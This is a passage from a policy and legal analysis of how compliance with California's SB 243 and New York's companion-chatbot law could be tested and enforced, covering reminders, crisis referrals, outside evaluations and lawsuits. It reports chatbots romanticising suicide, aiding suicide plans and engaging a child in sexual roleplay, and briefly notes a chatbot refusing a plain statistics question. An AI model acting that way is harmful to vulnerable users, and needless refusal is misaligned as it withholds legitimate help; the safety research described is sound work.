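With these records, the auditor could divide the number of reminders shown by the number due. Suppose 10,000 interactions by known minors lasted more than three hours but less than six, so each required one reminder. If the logs record 9,400 reminders displayed, the rate is 94 percent, and the auditor can investigate the other 600 cases. The auditor can do all of this without reading any conversations, because the duty depends on times and ages. Checking crisis referrals would be far more intrusive, since it depends on what people wrote.

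Neither law requires operators to keep such records or show them to anyone. Operators may keep some of these logs for engineering reasons, and a court could order them to hand over what they have, but an operator that deletes its display logs after a month breaks neither law. Davis Polk advised companies to document the evidence behind their self-harm protocols and monitor the figures that California will collect, but a company could follow that advice in full and still have no record of any reminder.

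### Checking with a test account

An outsider without the operator's records can check for the reminder with a test account. Researchers have already developed most of the method for other purposes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five popular companion apps, including Replika and Nomi, for manipulative design. A researcher followed a fixed script in each app on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen, using an account that nobody could trace to a real person. After the first round, two researchers annotated each app independently, then compared notes. They found 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information and disagreed about four. A reminder should be easier to identify than a manipulative design, so two people watching a recording ought to agree on whether one appeared.

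The same team reopened each app after 4 hours and again after 25. Those gaps would also work for testing New York's opening notice, which is usually optional after 4 hours but required after 25.

Other researchers have automated the conversation itself. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes running nine artificial personas through 25 scenarios on Replika and then on Character.AI, where the test produced 1,586 exchanges. If every persona went through every scenario, the Character.AI conversations averaged about seven exchanges each. That would take a few minutes, but a reminder test has to keep the conversation going for hours.

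A check of the two states' rules could work like this:

1. Set up new phones inside each state. Create an adult account in New York, and two accounts in California that give the user's age as 15 and 21.
2. Record the settings page and leave every setting alone. Then record the screen throughout, with a clock visible.
3. Send a scripted message every two minutes for six and a quarter hours. The New York account should show an opening notice and two reminders. The 15-year-old's account should show an AI disclosure and two reminders that also suggest a break. The 21-year-old's account may show nothing.
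4. Repeat the test with a 20-minute break after 100 minutes, then with a change of character, a change of device and a voice call. Rauh and colleagues used short clips of synthetic speech to protect their own privacy, and testers could do the same here.
5. Ask two people who did not run the chats to note when each notice appeared, what it said, how large it was and how long it stayed on the screen.

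The unbroken run gives the clearest result because it has no pauses to argue about. If a New York account shows no notice of any kind in six hours, no reading of "continuing" would excuse the operator, although the operator could still dispute that the law covers its product or a researcher's account. The run with a break would show how the operator counts the three hours. With the timings in the earlier example, a reminder at 7:00 suggests that the clock ran through the break, and one at 7:20 suggests that it stopped and resumed. If no reminder appears by 7:40, the break probably reset the clock.

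The California results need more caution because an adult tester who claims to be 15 is not a minor. The operator therefore cannot "know" that the tester is one, and a missing reminder might not violate SB 243. It would still be good evidence of how the product treats real 15-year-olds who give their true age. Testers could also claim to be 21 but talk about school for weeks. A reminder would then show that the operator uses what it learns from conversations, but a missing reminder would prove little.

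The time that testing takes limits how much testers can learn. Ten unbroken runs would take over 60 hours and offer 20 chances to see a reminder. If the system randomly drops one reminder in 20, the testers would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one failure. Raising that to 95 percent would take 59 chances, or nearly 180 hours of chat. Real failures also may not be random. A fault in one version of an app could hide every reminder on some phones and none on the testers' phones.

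A successful test shows only that the reminder worked for that account on that day. The operator might show other users a different version or change the feature the following week. Finding out how many real users saw the same reminder would require the operator's logs.

### What operators say they display

Companies have announced features that resemble the required reminders. In October 2024, more than a year before either law took effect, Character.AI announced a revised disclaimer in every chat reminding users that the AI is not a real person, and a notification for users who had spent an hour on the platform. The notification would come well within the three-hour limit, but would satisfy New York's rule only if it also told users that they were not communicating with a human. The disclaimer has the right message, but it may be the kind of permanent label whose legal status is uncertain.

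OpenAI announced in August 2025 that ChatGPT would encourage users to take breaks during long sessions. It did not commit to an interval, and a suggestion to take a break is not enough for known minors in California, who must also be reminded that the chatbot is not human.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors. If Character.AI enforces the ban, it will have no such users in those chats and won't owe anyone there the reminder, including a teenager who gets in by claiming to be an adult. New York's rule would still apply to everyone who remains.

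Operators may also show notices that the law does not require. Skadden advised companies to consider giving California's general AI disclosure even if they believe many consumers will realise they are not talking to a human. A reminder shown to an adult in California could therefore be a legal precaution, and it would not show that the operator handles minors' accounts correctly.

### Whether the reminders help or harm

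A reminder that appears on time may still not help users. In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that mandatory reminders may be ineffective or even harmful. They drew on earlier research about people's relationships with chatbots.

Their first objection is that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports that several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots understand that their companions are not human and become attached anyway. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a post by a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine" and then worried about what would happen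 to it without them.

An experiment with a different purpose supports this objection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosures made people harder to persuade. Before a conversation with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, some participants saw a label identifying it as AI, others saw a disclosure of its persuasive intent, and a control group saw neither. Of the 494 people in the AI-label group, 483 (97.8 percent) remembered the label afterwards. But 98 percent of the control group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, compared with 99 percent of those who saw the label, so the label told almost nobody anything new. Disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion, which suggests that a notice can work if it contains information people lack. Each notice appeared once, before a single conversation, so the result does not show how a repeated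 notice affects someone months into a relationship with a companion chatbot.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in chatbots because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to deepen emotional closeness. In an interview, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo adds that people who share more intimate details also take greater privacy risks, since companion platforms lack the confidentiality duties that therapists have. The argument about attachment is less convincing, because if nearly all users already know that the chatbot is artificial, a reminder gives them little new reason to confide in it or to hold back. The reminder would have to work by bringing that knowledge to mind at a particular moment, and nobody has shown whether that would make people confide more or less.

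The possibility of distress is more serious. Some users take comfort from a companion and are also sad that it is not human, and Laestadius argues that reminding isolated people of this could make them feel even more alone. She and Campos-Castillo warn that, in the most extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* connects this risk to the death of Sewell Setzer, whose Character.AI "girlfriend" reportedly asked him to "come home" shortly before he died, and treats the request as a sign that he already knew the chatbot was an AI. The case suggests that this knowledge did not protect him, but it is much weaker evidence that reminders are dangerous, because the message was the chatbot speaking in character, not a reminder.

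The same work suggests using affect control theory to design gentler reminders. The theory holds that people feel uneasy when events clash with the identities they have assigned to those involved, and researchers can express the size of the clash as a "deflection" score. A chatbot that responds to a romantic gesture by immediately saying it is an AI might produce a high score. Researchers could compare scores for different wordings and timings before testing any on users.

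The notice's wording may matter a good deal, and accounts of the law sometimes get it wrong. Higley's interview describes New York's notice as also telling users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but that line comes from the March 2025 bill. The enacted law omits it, so operators are free to leave it out. If being told that a companion has no feelings causes distress in particular, that would be an argument against the dropped wording.

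Laestadius wants researchers to identify when operators should send reminders and when they should pause them. The current rules allow some of this flexibility, since an operator could show a reminder after two and a half hours, during a light conversation, to avoid interrupting an intense one at three hours. But it could not delay a reminder past three hours, even if a clinician thought that was safer. Allowing such delays might be better for some users, but compliance would be harder to check, because an outsider who saw no reminder could not tell whether the operator had deliberately delayed it or the feature was broken.

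The closest long-term experiment, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games, and did not test reminders. It followed 183 participants for 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder might weaken that link by making the chatbot seem less human. But the trial did not assign people to see the chatbot as more or less human, so the link may reflect differences between the participants.

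Researchers could test the reminders' effects directly by randomly assigning companion users to different reminders, or to none where the law allows it, and comparing their attachment, distress and time spent chatting. In New York, an operator could vary the wording and show some users more frequent reminders, but it could not lawfully remind anyone less often than every three hours. The researchers would also need display logs to confirm that each reminder appeared on the user's screen, and neither law requires operators to keep such logs.

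## 2026: what outside tests of chatbots found

In the laws' first year, several research teams tested chatbots without access to company records. Most studied how chatbots answer someone in distress, so their results bear much more on the crisis referral than on the reminders. No team scored chatbots against SB 243 or Article 47. In the test closest to the laws' subject, the two companion apps rarely referred a suicidal user to help.

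### MIRROR-Eval: simulated users in a suicidal crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called MIRROR-Eval. All but one of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They held every conversation through the chatbots' public interfaces and finished in July 2026, when both states' laws were in force.

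The team tested eight configurations of six products. The companion apps were Replika and Character.AI, the latter tested with three characters (a best friend, a bully and a therapist). The general chatbots were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Another AI model played the user, following one of six personas that included a 13-year-old girl, a 17-year-old boy and a 68-year-old widow. Each persona had an ideation stage, in which the user had passive thoughts of suicide and no plan, and a planning stage, in which the user had a method or a time in mind. The team ran ten 20-turn conversations for every combination of configuration, persona and stage, for a total of 960.

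For each turn, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labelled how serious the user's risk was, whether the chatbot recognised it, and which of 16 listed behaviours the reply showed. Nine of the behaviours are harmful, such as endorsing a suicide plan, and seven are protective.

The team measures crisis-referral coverage as the share of conversations in which the judge applies at least one of two protective labels. One label is for replies that offer crisis line numbers, helpline information or a mental health referral. The other is for replies that treat the message as urgent, assess the user's safety and direct the user to a crisis service. A conversation counts if it contains one such reply anywhere in its 20 turns.

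| | Companion apps | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a referral, ideation stage | 13 of 240 (5.4%) | 199 of 240 (82.9%) |
| Conversations with a referral, planning stage | 43 of 240 (17.9%) | 232 of 240 (96.7%) |
| Harmful behaviours per conversation, both stages | 15.1 | 5.0 |

Coverage is a looser standard than either law's. Advice to see a therapist could count, although both laws require a referral to a crisis service. A hotline number counts the same whether it appears in the first reply or the last. The share of companion-app conversations with a timely and legally adequate referral could therefore be lower than 5.4 percent.

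Even so, GPT-5.4 rated the companion apps as fully recognising the user's risk in 44 to 58 percent of conversations, depending on the configuration. That matters in New York, where the duty to refer begins when the system detects a suicidal expression. An operator would have some trouble explaining a reply that acknowledged suicidal thoughts but offered no hotline, though it could answer that a separate filter does the detecting and missed the message.

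SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide, and the results on this were even worse. In 170 of the 240 planning-stage conversations with companion apps, at least one reply romanticised suicide, helped with the plan or gave information about methods. When the simulated widow said she was about to attempt suicide, Replika's reply amounted to a gentle goodnight.

The general chatbots differed a lot from one another. Grok 4.3 showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 82.5 percent of its conversations, a rate in the same range as the companion apps, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10 percent. One Grok reply would have passed a test that looked only for hotline numbers, because it gave the simulated 13-year-old two crisis lines, but it also told her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

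### How far to trust the labels

Six experts reviewed the rubric. The five who agreed to be named are a counselling psychologist, a specialist from a health ministry office and three members of the Singapore Computer Society's AI ethics chapter. Each expert said whether they agreed with the definition of every label, and agreement averaged between 90 and 95 percent for each part of the rubric. Only four of the six accepted the definition of "early signs" of risk, and only four accepted that of a chatbot that substitutes for professional care.

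The experts' agreement supports the category definitions, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 labelled the transcripts accurately, because the experts did not check those labels. Liao and colleagues also acknowledge that a single judge may favour some providers, and the judge here, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5.

This probably matters less for referrals than for the subtler labels, since a hotline number is easier to spot than a reply that glorifies suicide. The judge's errors could explain the gap between 5 and 83 percent only if it missed most of the companion apps' referrals while catching those of the general chatbots.

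A stronger objection to the design is that every simulated user was suicidal, so an app that displayed a hotline after every message would have scored 100 percent. The test could detect missed referrals but could not measure the false alarm rate, which is the share of conversations without suicidal expressions that a system flags by mistake.

Chatbots are sometimes too cautious. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how AI companies handle suicide risk, describes a 2025 test by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which Gemini would not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. In a 2026 test by a team that included RAND researchers, Gemini answered that question every time.

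### What MIRROR-Eval can show about compliance

Liao and colleagues did not set out to test compliance, and they state that no mandatory safety standards for companion chatbots exist. Several features of the study's design limit how California or New York regulators could use the results.

The first is location. The personas live in Singapore and some of their language is Singlish, the local form of English. The paper does not give the accounts' locations, but they were probably outside California and New York, and an operator can show different notices in different places. (The two crisis lines that Grok offered are American. That could point to an account in the United States, or Grok may simply have given the numbers it produces most often.)

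Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats, so the accounts used for the two teenage personas were presumably registered to adults. The test therefore shows little about how the company treats users it knows are minors. Its results are still relevant to the crisis rules, which protect users of every age.

Pop-ups may matter most, because one that shows a suicide prevention hotline is a referral under either law but appears outside the chat, so a researcher who saves only the text of the replies will miss it. Character.AI announced in October 2024 that it would show such a pop-up when it detected certain keywords, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The paper does not state whether the team recorded pop-ups. It does report that a content filter interrupted one Character.AI conversation at turn 18, and that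 no crisis resource appeared in that conversation. The team therefore noticed at least some of what happened outside the chat, which makes it less likely that unrecorded pop-ups account for the whole gap.

MIRROR-Eval provides no evidence on the reminders. Twenty turns with an automated user would hardly last three hours, and the rubric has no item on AI disclosures. The team opened 960 conversations and could have recorded whether each began with the kind of notice New York requires, but it did not set out to study this.

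The results are still good grounds for suspicion. If Character.AI and Replika behave in California as they did in this test, their crisis protocols are failing for most suicidal users. A tester in Los Angeles with a screen recorder could check this in a few days, because at the rates in the table, 20 ideation-stage conversations would yield about one referral from a companion app and about 17 from a general chatbot.

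### Why a test of the bare model may not describe the app

MIRROR-Eval tested the products themselves, which is slow. Many researchers instead use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and receive its reply. Developers use the same interfaces to build their own products. Tests through an API skip the layers that a consumer app adds to the model, including a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block or replace replies, and pop-ups.

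Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, compared chatbots' answers on public websites with their answers through APIs. They used 30 questions about suicide that 13 clinicians had earlier sorted into five levels of risk. In February and March 2026, they put each question to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the API, collecting 30,000 answers. Another model, GPT-4o mini, classified answers as direct if they gave specific information in response to the question, and as indirect if they were refusals or generic safety messages. The researchers checked a sample of 300 classifications against those of human coders, which MIRROR-Eval did not do, and found 96.3 percent agreement.

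| Questions | Direct answers through the API | Direct answers on the website |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 77.4% | 62.2% |
| High risk | 80.1% | 48.4% |
| Very high risk | 24.8% | 4.6% |

The chatbots were more cautious overall on their websites than through their APIs, most clearly on dangerous questions. When asked about the lethality of one method, Claude answered directly every time through the API and never on its website. But Gemini gave more direct answers on its website than through the API, and on the same lethality question ChatGPT answered directly once in 100 tries through the API and 25 times on its website. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results to estimate what users see.

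The study is less informative about crisis referrals. Cantor and colleagues counted referrals only in direct answers to the two riskiest groups of questions, where 73.9 percent of website answers and 64.4 percent of API answers included one. The count excludes the most direct request for help in the set, from a user who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, because that question was in the medium-risk group. Each conversation consisted of a single question, and the team tested no companion apps.

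An earlier experiment, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), looked at referrals in longer conversations. It ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with two older models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. A simulated user brought up conspiracy theories, manic ideas or invented science, and two research assistants graded every reply. ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the differences were smaller, and the API version behaved better overall. The graders agreed only moderately with each other, but their disagreement is unlikely to explain a 40-fold difference.

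Kirgis and colleagues also tested the same API connection twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had reversed. Companies can change a model without announcing it, so passing a test in March is weak evidence that a model would still pass in May.

The mismatch also appears outside mental health. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems on nine standard benchmarks and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percent lower in the chat interface than through the API. The correlation between the systems' rankings in the two settings was only 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order.

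The choice of system prompt is another problem for researchers who rely on APIs. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used APIs to run 32,555 simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health with 18 chatbots. In about half of them, the researchers added a prompt stating that the user was between 13 and 17 and instructing the chatbot to avoid romantic roleplay and direct teenagers in immediate danger to crisis support. A real app might use similar instructions, or it might instruct the model to play a devoted boyfriend, and outsiders often cannot find out which. According to Cantor and colleagues, Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their chat products, while OpenAI and Meta do not.

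Testing the underlying model alone is probably least informative for companion apps, because the character is so large a part of the product. The three Character.AI characters in MIRROR-Eval ran on the same model, but at the ideation stage the bully averaged 4.6 shaming replies per conversation and the best friend averaged 0.02. A test of that model alone would not have predicted both figures.

Cantor and colleagues suggest that companies offer researchers a stable connection that behaves like the public product. That would make large tests much easier, but outsiders would have to trust that it matched the app and would still need to spot-check the app. Their work suggests that testing the app directly is feasible. A script logged in to each website, submitted the questions and saved the replies, and its results closely matched those from 330 questions that people entered by hand. Because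 the script saved replies as plain text, a compliance tester would have to add screenshots to catch pop-ups.

### What a walk-through of five apps recorded about disclosure

The Trinity College Dublin walk-through of manipulative design is the only one of these studies to examine companion apps screen by screen. Rauh and colleagues started with more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users that focus on simulated relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They recorded each app in three rounds, during sign-up, in use before any payment, and in use after buying a subscription. They made 575 observations, 171 of which concerned design that makes characters seem human.

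The results do not include a count of AI disclosures, so they do not show how many of the five apps told users that they were talking to a machine. One finding bears directly on California's reasonable-person test for adult users. Linky lets users chat with other people as well as with AI characters and sends them many unsolicited messages. Its notifications do not make clear which senders are human, so a user could reasonably be misled.

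The case is weaker for the other apps. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, like a dating profile, and Replika keeps a diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Even with these details, someone who has just designed a companion's face and personality is unlikely to mistake it for a person.

The walk-through dates from November 2025, before SB 243 took effect, and the team picked the apps from the Irish and UK versions of the Google Play Store, so it can't show what the same apps display in California today. The team also collected 13,984 public reviews of the five apps and searched them for complaints that matched a written description of each behaviour. A researcher could easily run the same search for complaints about being told that the companion is an AI. Finding none would prove little, but a run of complaints from one date onwards would suggest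 that an app had started showing reminders.

### Tests that start from a law

Researchers have built chatbot tests from other laws. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) took 65 court decisions about people who gave legal advice without a licence. They rewrote the facts of each case as a user's request for help and based the scoring on the judges' reasoning. They put the requests to 23 models and classified 58.4 percent of the responses as work that courts reserve for lawyers.

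*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) scored four models partly against an Illinois law that restricts AI in therapy. A model failed a scenario outright if it offered a diagnosis or missed a crisis. The four models detected between 11.8 and 44.8 percent of crises. These low scores support Madad's argument that products need automatic crisis routing, but Madad works for a company in the caregiving field and already had reason to argue this. The scores are also rough because the test used only 17 scenarios.

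The companion laws are too new to have produced many court decisions, so a tester would have to score conversations against the wording of the statutes. California's referral rule is fairly simple to score. The tester checks whether the user expressed suicidal thoughts, whether a message then named a crisis service, and how many turns passed in between. New York's "reasonable efforts" standard is harder to score because a court would have to decide how many failures are reasonable.

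### The protocols that operators have published

SB 243 requires operators to publish details of their crisis protocols on their websites, but lets them decide how much detail to give and where to put it. There is no official list of operators, so an outsider has to search company by company and may miss a page that exists. At least four companies have put something online.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol*, last updated in December 2025, covers its chatbot Pi and cites the California law. If the company detects content about suicide or self-harm, Pi should immediately acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support and direct them to local crisis resources. In *Urgent Help and Support Services*, CHAI, whose app has many AI characters, promises to scan every user message in real time, withhold or replace the reply when it finds self-harm content, and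 show a notification with crisis services when a user expresses self-harm intent.

JanitorAI, another character platform, links from its content guidelines to a page on compliance with SB 243. Anthropic has published a protocol for Claude, a general chatbot. It describes an "evidence-based" approach, the phrase SB 243 uses for measuring suicidal ideation. It also describes measures that connect users with crisis support "where appropriate". None of the four protocols covers Character.AI or Replika, so MIRROR-Eval's results for companion apps cannot be compared with them.

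Some of the commitments are much easier to test than others.

| Commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| CHAI: scan every user message | Nothing directly, because scanning leaves no trace on the screen |
| CHAI: withhold or replace the reply | A withheld reply is visible, but a replaced one looks like any other |
| CHAI: show a crisis notification | Whether it appears, and after which messages |
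| Inflection AI: acknowledge distress immediately | Whether the next reply does so |
| Inflection AI: direct users to local resources | Whether the services match the tester's location |
| Anthropic: connect users to support "where appropriate" | Very little, because Anthropic can call a missing referral appropriate |

CHAI's wording also leaves a gap. Its notification depends on self-harm intent, but SB 243 requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation. A user who writes that they wish they would not wake up tomorrow has expressed ideation without clear intent. MIRROR-Eval's ideation-stage personas write similar messages, so a tester could check for this gap by running them on CHAI from a California account.

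*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, reports that chatbots have become much better at responding when a simulated teenager states a suicidal wish outright. Most also gave crisis resources when Common Sense Media's testers used the vaguer, more gradual language typical of teenagers. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, it received harmful content 44 percent of the time. An operator could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a fair check of its protocol would need more than one carefully phrased script.

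Inflection AI and CHAI both make their responses depend on detection. If a tester plainly states suicidal intent and no hotline appears, either company can reply that its system did not detect the message and that it followed its protocol. That answer might help in New York, but it should help less in California, where the duty to refer does not depend on detection.

Operators have a reason to keep some details private, since a list of trigger words would show users how to avoid them. They could publish a detection rate without that risk: the share of conversations with real suicidal expressions that their system flags. Nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to have protocols for detecting suicidal expressions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, so one published rate could inform regulators outside California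 too. Outside testers could also check it. If a company claimed to detect 95 percent of suicidal conversations and a tester saw referrals in two of 20 such conversations, either the claim would be wrong or the company would be detecting users in danger without referring them.

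## 2026: lawsuits and attorneys general as the means of enforcement

Outside tests can show that a chatbot failed to refer a suicidal user to help, but someone then has to sue the operator. By early December 2026, families in California had invoked SB 243 in at least two suits, while New York's attorney general appeared to have brought none under Article 47.

### The first suits to invoke SB 243

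On 4 November 2026, two law firms sued Google in Santa Clara County Superior Court on behalf of the parents of a 13-year-old girl identified as Emma. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), she began using Gemini in December 2025 on her school-issued laptop, through AI Mode, a chatbot inside Google's search engine. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month, in sessions that ran late into the night. Her parents allege that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Besides the SB 243 claim, they bring five traditional ones, including negligence and defective design.

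In the other suit, in Los Angeles Superior Court, a nine-year-old girl's family is suing Google and the developer of PolyBuzz, a companion app. According to KTVU's *Google, PolyBuzz sued over alleged abuse of nine-year-old girl*, the girl told the app that she was under 13 as soon as she opened it. Her family alleges that PolyBuzz still failed to display legally required warnings and then engaged her in days of violent, sexually explicit roleplay. They say Google lured her to the app with a targeted advertisement on YouTube.

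No court seems to have ruled on either SB 243 claim, and both raise questions that a judge may have to settle before reaching the facts. Google can argue that AI Mode is a search tool covered by the exclusion for bots used only for productivity and similar purposes, although thousands of messages from a child in crisis make "only" hard to defend. Anything Gemini wrote before 1 January 2026 predates the law. Emma's parents also complain that nobody alerted them or the school, but SB 243 requires operators to give the user a referral, not to alert anyone else.

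In the PolyBuzz case, the developer could argue that it doesn't "know" a child's age just because she typed it to a chatbot. Accepting this argument would reward operators for not reading what their systems receive. If the SB 243 claim extends to Google, the court would also have to decide whether an app store makes a chatbot available to users and so counts as an operator.

### What an injured user has to prove

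Suppose a 16-year-old who gave her true age chats with a companion chatbot for five hours one evening. The app never shows her a reminder, and when she writes that she wants to die, it doesn't show her a hotline. She harms herself that night, and her treatment costs $8,000. Assume that SB 243 covers the app and that she can prove both failures.

She must then show an "injury in fact", a phrase courts use to decide who may sue. California's Supreme Court has interpreted the same words in another statute to mean a concrete harm to the plaintiff personally, actual or imminent. A physical injury or a medical bill clearly qualifies, but lost sleep or a bad week might not. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) predicts extensive litigation over which harms qualify.

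The injury must also come "as a result of" the violation, which is probably the hardest part to prove. For the missing referral, the plaintiff would have to persuade the court that seeing a hotline number would have changed what happened. That is plausible, and an expert could testify about it. For the missing reminder, the operator could cite research suggesting that nearly all users already know they are talking to a machine. She would do better to argue that a suggestion to take a break might have ended the conversation earlier, but nobody has measured how often break reminders shorten conversations.

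Under SB 243, a plaintiff who wins recovers the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If she proved two violations and $8,000 in actual damages, she would recover the $8,000, since the fixed amount would be only $2,000. The fixed amount helps people whose injuries are real but hard to measure in dollars. Innovation & Tech Today describes SB 243 as allowing suits "even without showing actual harm", which is misleading. An injured plaintiff can collect $1,000 per violation without proving a financial loss, but someone with no injury can't sue.

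Under SB 243, an operator that loses in court would owe the plaintiff reasonable legal fees as well as damages, so a lawyer might take a case worth only a few thousand dollars. The lawyer would still take a risk, because an expert who can interpret the operator's logs might cost more than the damages, and the law awards nothing to a plaintiff who loses.

Larger sums depend on what counts as one violation. Innovation & Tech Today suggests that a court could count each chatbot, each user or each visit. If one user made 30 visits, spread over four characters, and the operator failed to show one required notice each time, those methods would give four violations, one or 30.

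| What counts as one violation | One user | 10,000 such users |
|---|---|---|
| Each user | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Each chatbot character | $4,000 | $40 million |
| Each visit | $30,000 | $300 million |

The last column assumes a class action in which every user can show an injury. That may be unrealistic, because a missed reminder affects each person differently, and a court may refuse to hear thousands of such claims together.

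### What court-ordered disclosure could reach

The best argument for private suits is that they can force an operator to disclose its records. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties exchange evidence, a plaintiff can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath. She could ask for records that SB 243's yearly report will not contain, such as the times of her messages, the log of notices, the age the operator had on file and any internal reports that reminders were failing.

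Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that at least one operator holds much of the relevant data. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), 40 state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company stores chat content, usage patterns and both "declared and inferred ages". KALW's *Bonta, others, sue to stop AI company from selling private conversations* (2026) puts the number of accounts involved at more than 21 million, over 2 million of them registered to minors. An inferred age could be especially useful in an SB 243 case. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the company's software estimated her age at 15, she would have some evidence that the company knew she was a minor. The company might reply that an estimate does not amount to knowledge.

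One user's lawsuit could also reveal a wider failure. If the operator claims that a glitch stopped her reminder from appearing, her lawyers can ask how many other reminders it stopped. A judge might limit that request to protect other users' privacy, but the operator can count the notices shown and missed without disclosing anyone's conversations.

The public may never see the answers, though, because courts often let companies mark sensitive documents as confidential, and settlements usually end a case before trial. The trade groups that opposed SB 243 warned of this, and Character.AI's settlements with five families support their warning.

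Records can also be deleted or sold. Character.AI planned to auction its platform and user data on 1 December. Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). They have good reason to oppose selling children's private conversations, but deleting all the data would also destroy the evidence of whether those children saw a reminder or a hotline. A court could preserve that evidence by keeping the times, ages and notice logs under seal while blocking the sale of the conversations. A bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company, whereas states can generally continue actions to enforce their laws.

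### Why most missed reminders will never reach a court

A user can't easily notice a missing reminder. Many teenagers won't know that SB 243 entitles them to one, and the law doesn't require operators to tell them. In both suits so far, the family learned of serious harm first. A missed reminder that did no visible damage would have given neither family a reason to look. Emma's parents found out about the harm because a former counselor, who had left the school nine months earlier, still received alerts from its misconfigured monitoring software. The PolyBuzz complaint draws on logs of the girl's chats, according to Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026).

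Parents who check their child's chatbot conversations may not get the full record. EdTech Law Center says that Google gives ordinary account holders complete transcripts of their conversations with its AI but withholds them for student accounts. Even a transcript of the whole conversation might not include pop-up notices.

Plaintiffs also need specific facts before they can demand the operator's records. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed a proposed class action over Gemini because the plaintiffs hadn't given enough detail about what data Google accessed. The judge allowed them to try again. That case concerned privacy, and the two SB 243 suits are in state courts with their own rules, but a family that only suspects a chatbot didn't give a required reminder could face the same problem.

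Terms of service are another barrier, because consumer apps commonly require users to take disputes to arbitration and give up the right to join a class action. Arbitrators usually order less disclosure than courts do, and they hear cases in private. Without a class action, 10,000 users with $1,000 claims would have to bring them one at a time. SB 243 doesn't prohibit such terms, and if it did, federal law favouring arbitration might override the ban.

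California generally lets people cancel contracts they made before turning 18, which gives minors a way to avoid arbitration. That helps with claims over missed reminders, but an adult whose chatbot ignored a suicidal message would have more trouble avoiding arbitration.

### Who is injured by a false referral count?

Private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce SB 243's reporting duty. An operator that issued 5,000 crisis referrals in 2026 could report 45,000 to the Office of Suicide Prevention. The figure would mislead anyone who read it, but the statute lets a person sue only if the false report injured them.

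A parent could claim that a falsely high referral count persuaded them to let their child use the app, and that the child was later harmed when the chatbot missed a plea for help. The missed referral would be a much more direct cause of that injury than the false report, so the parent would have a stronger case suing over the referral. A competitor that reported honestly might claim that it lost customers. SB 243 gives the right to sue to "a person", not just users, so a company might qualify, but it would have to show that people chose apps by comparing referral counts. Researchers and journalists could argue that the law promised them accurate information. Federal courts sometimes recognise that kind of injury, but it is uncertain whether a court would do so under SB 243.

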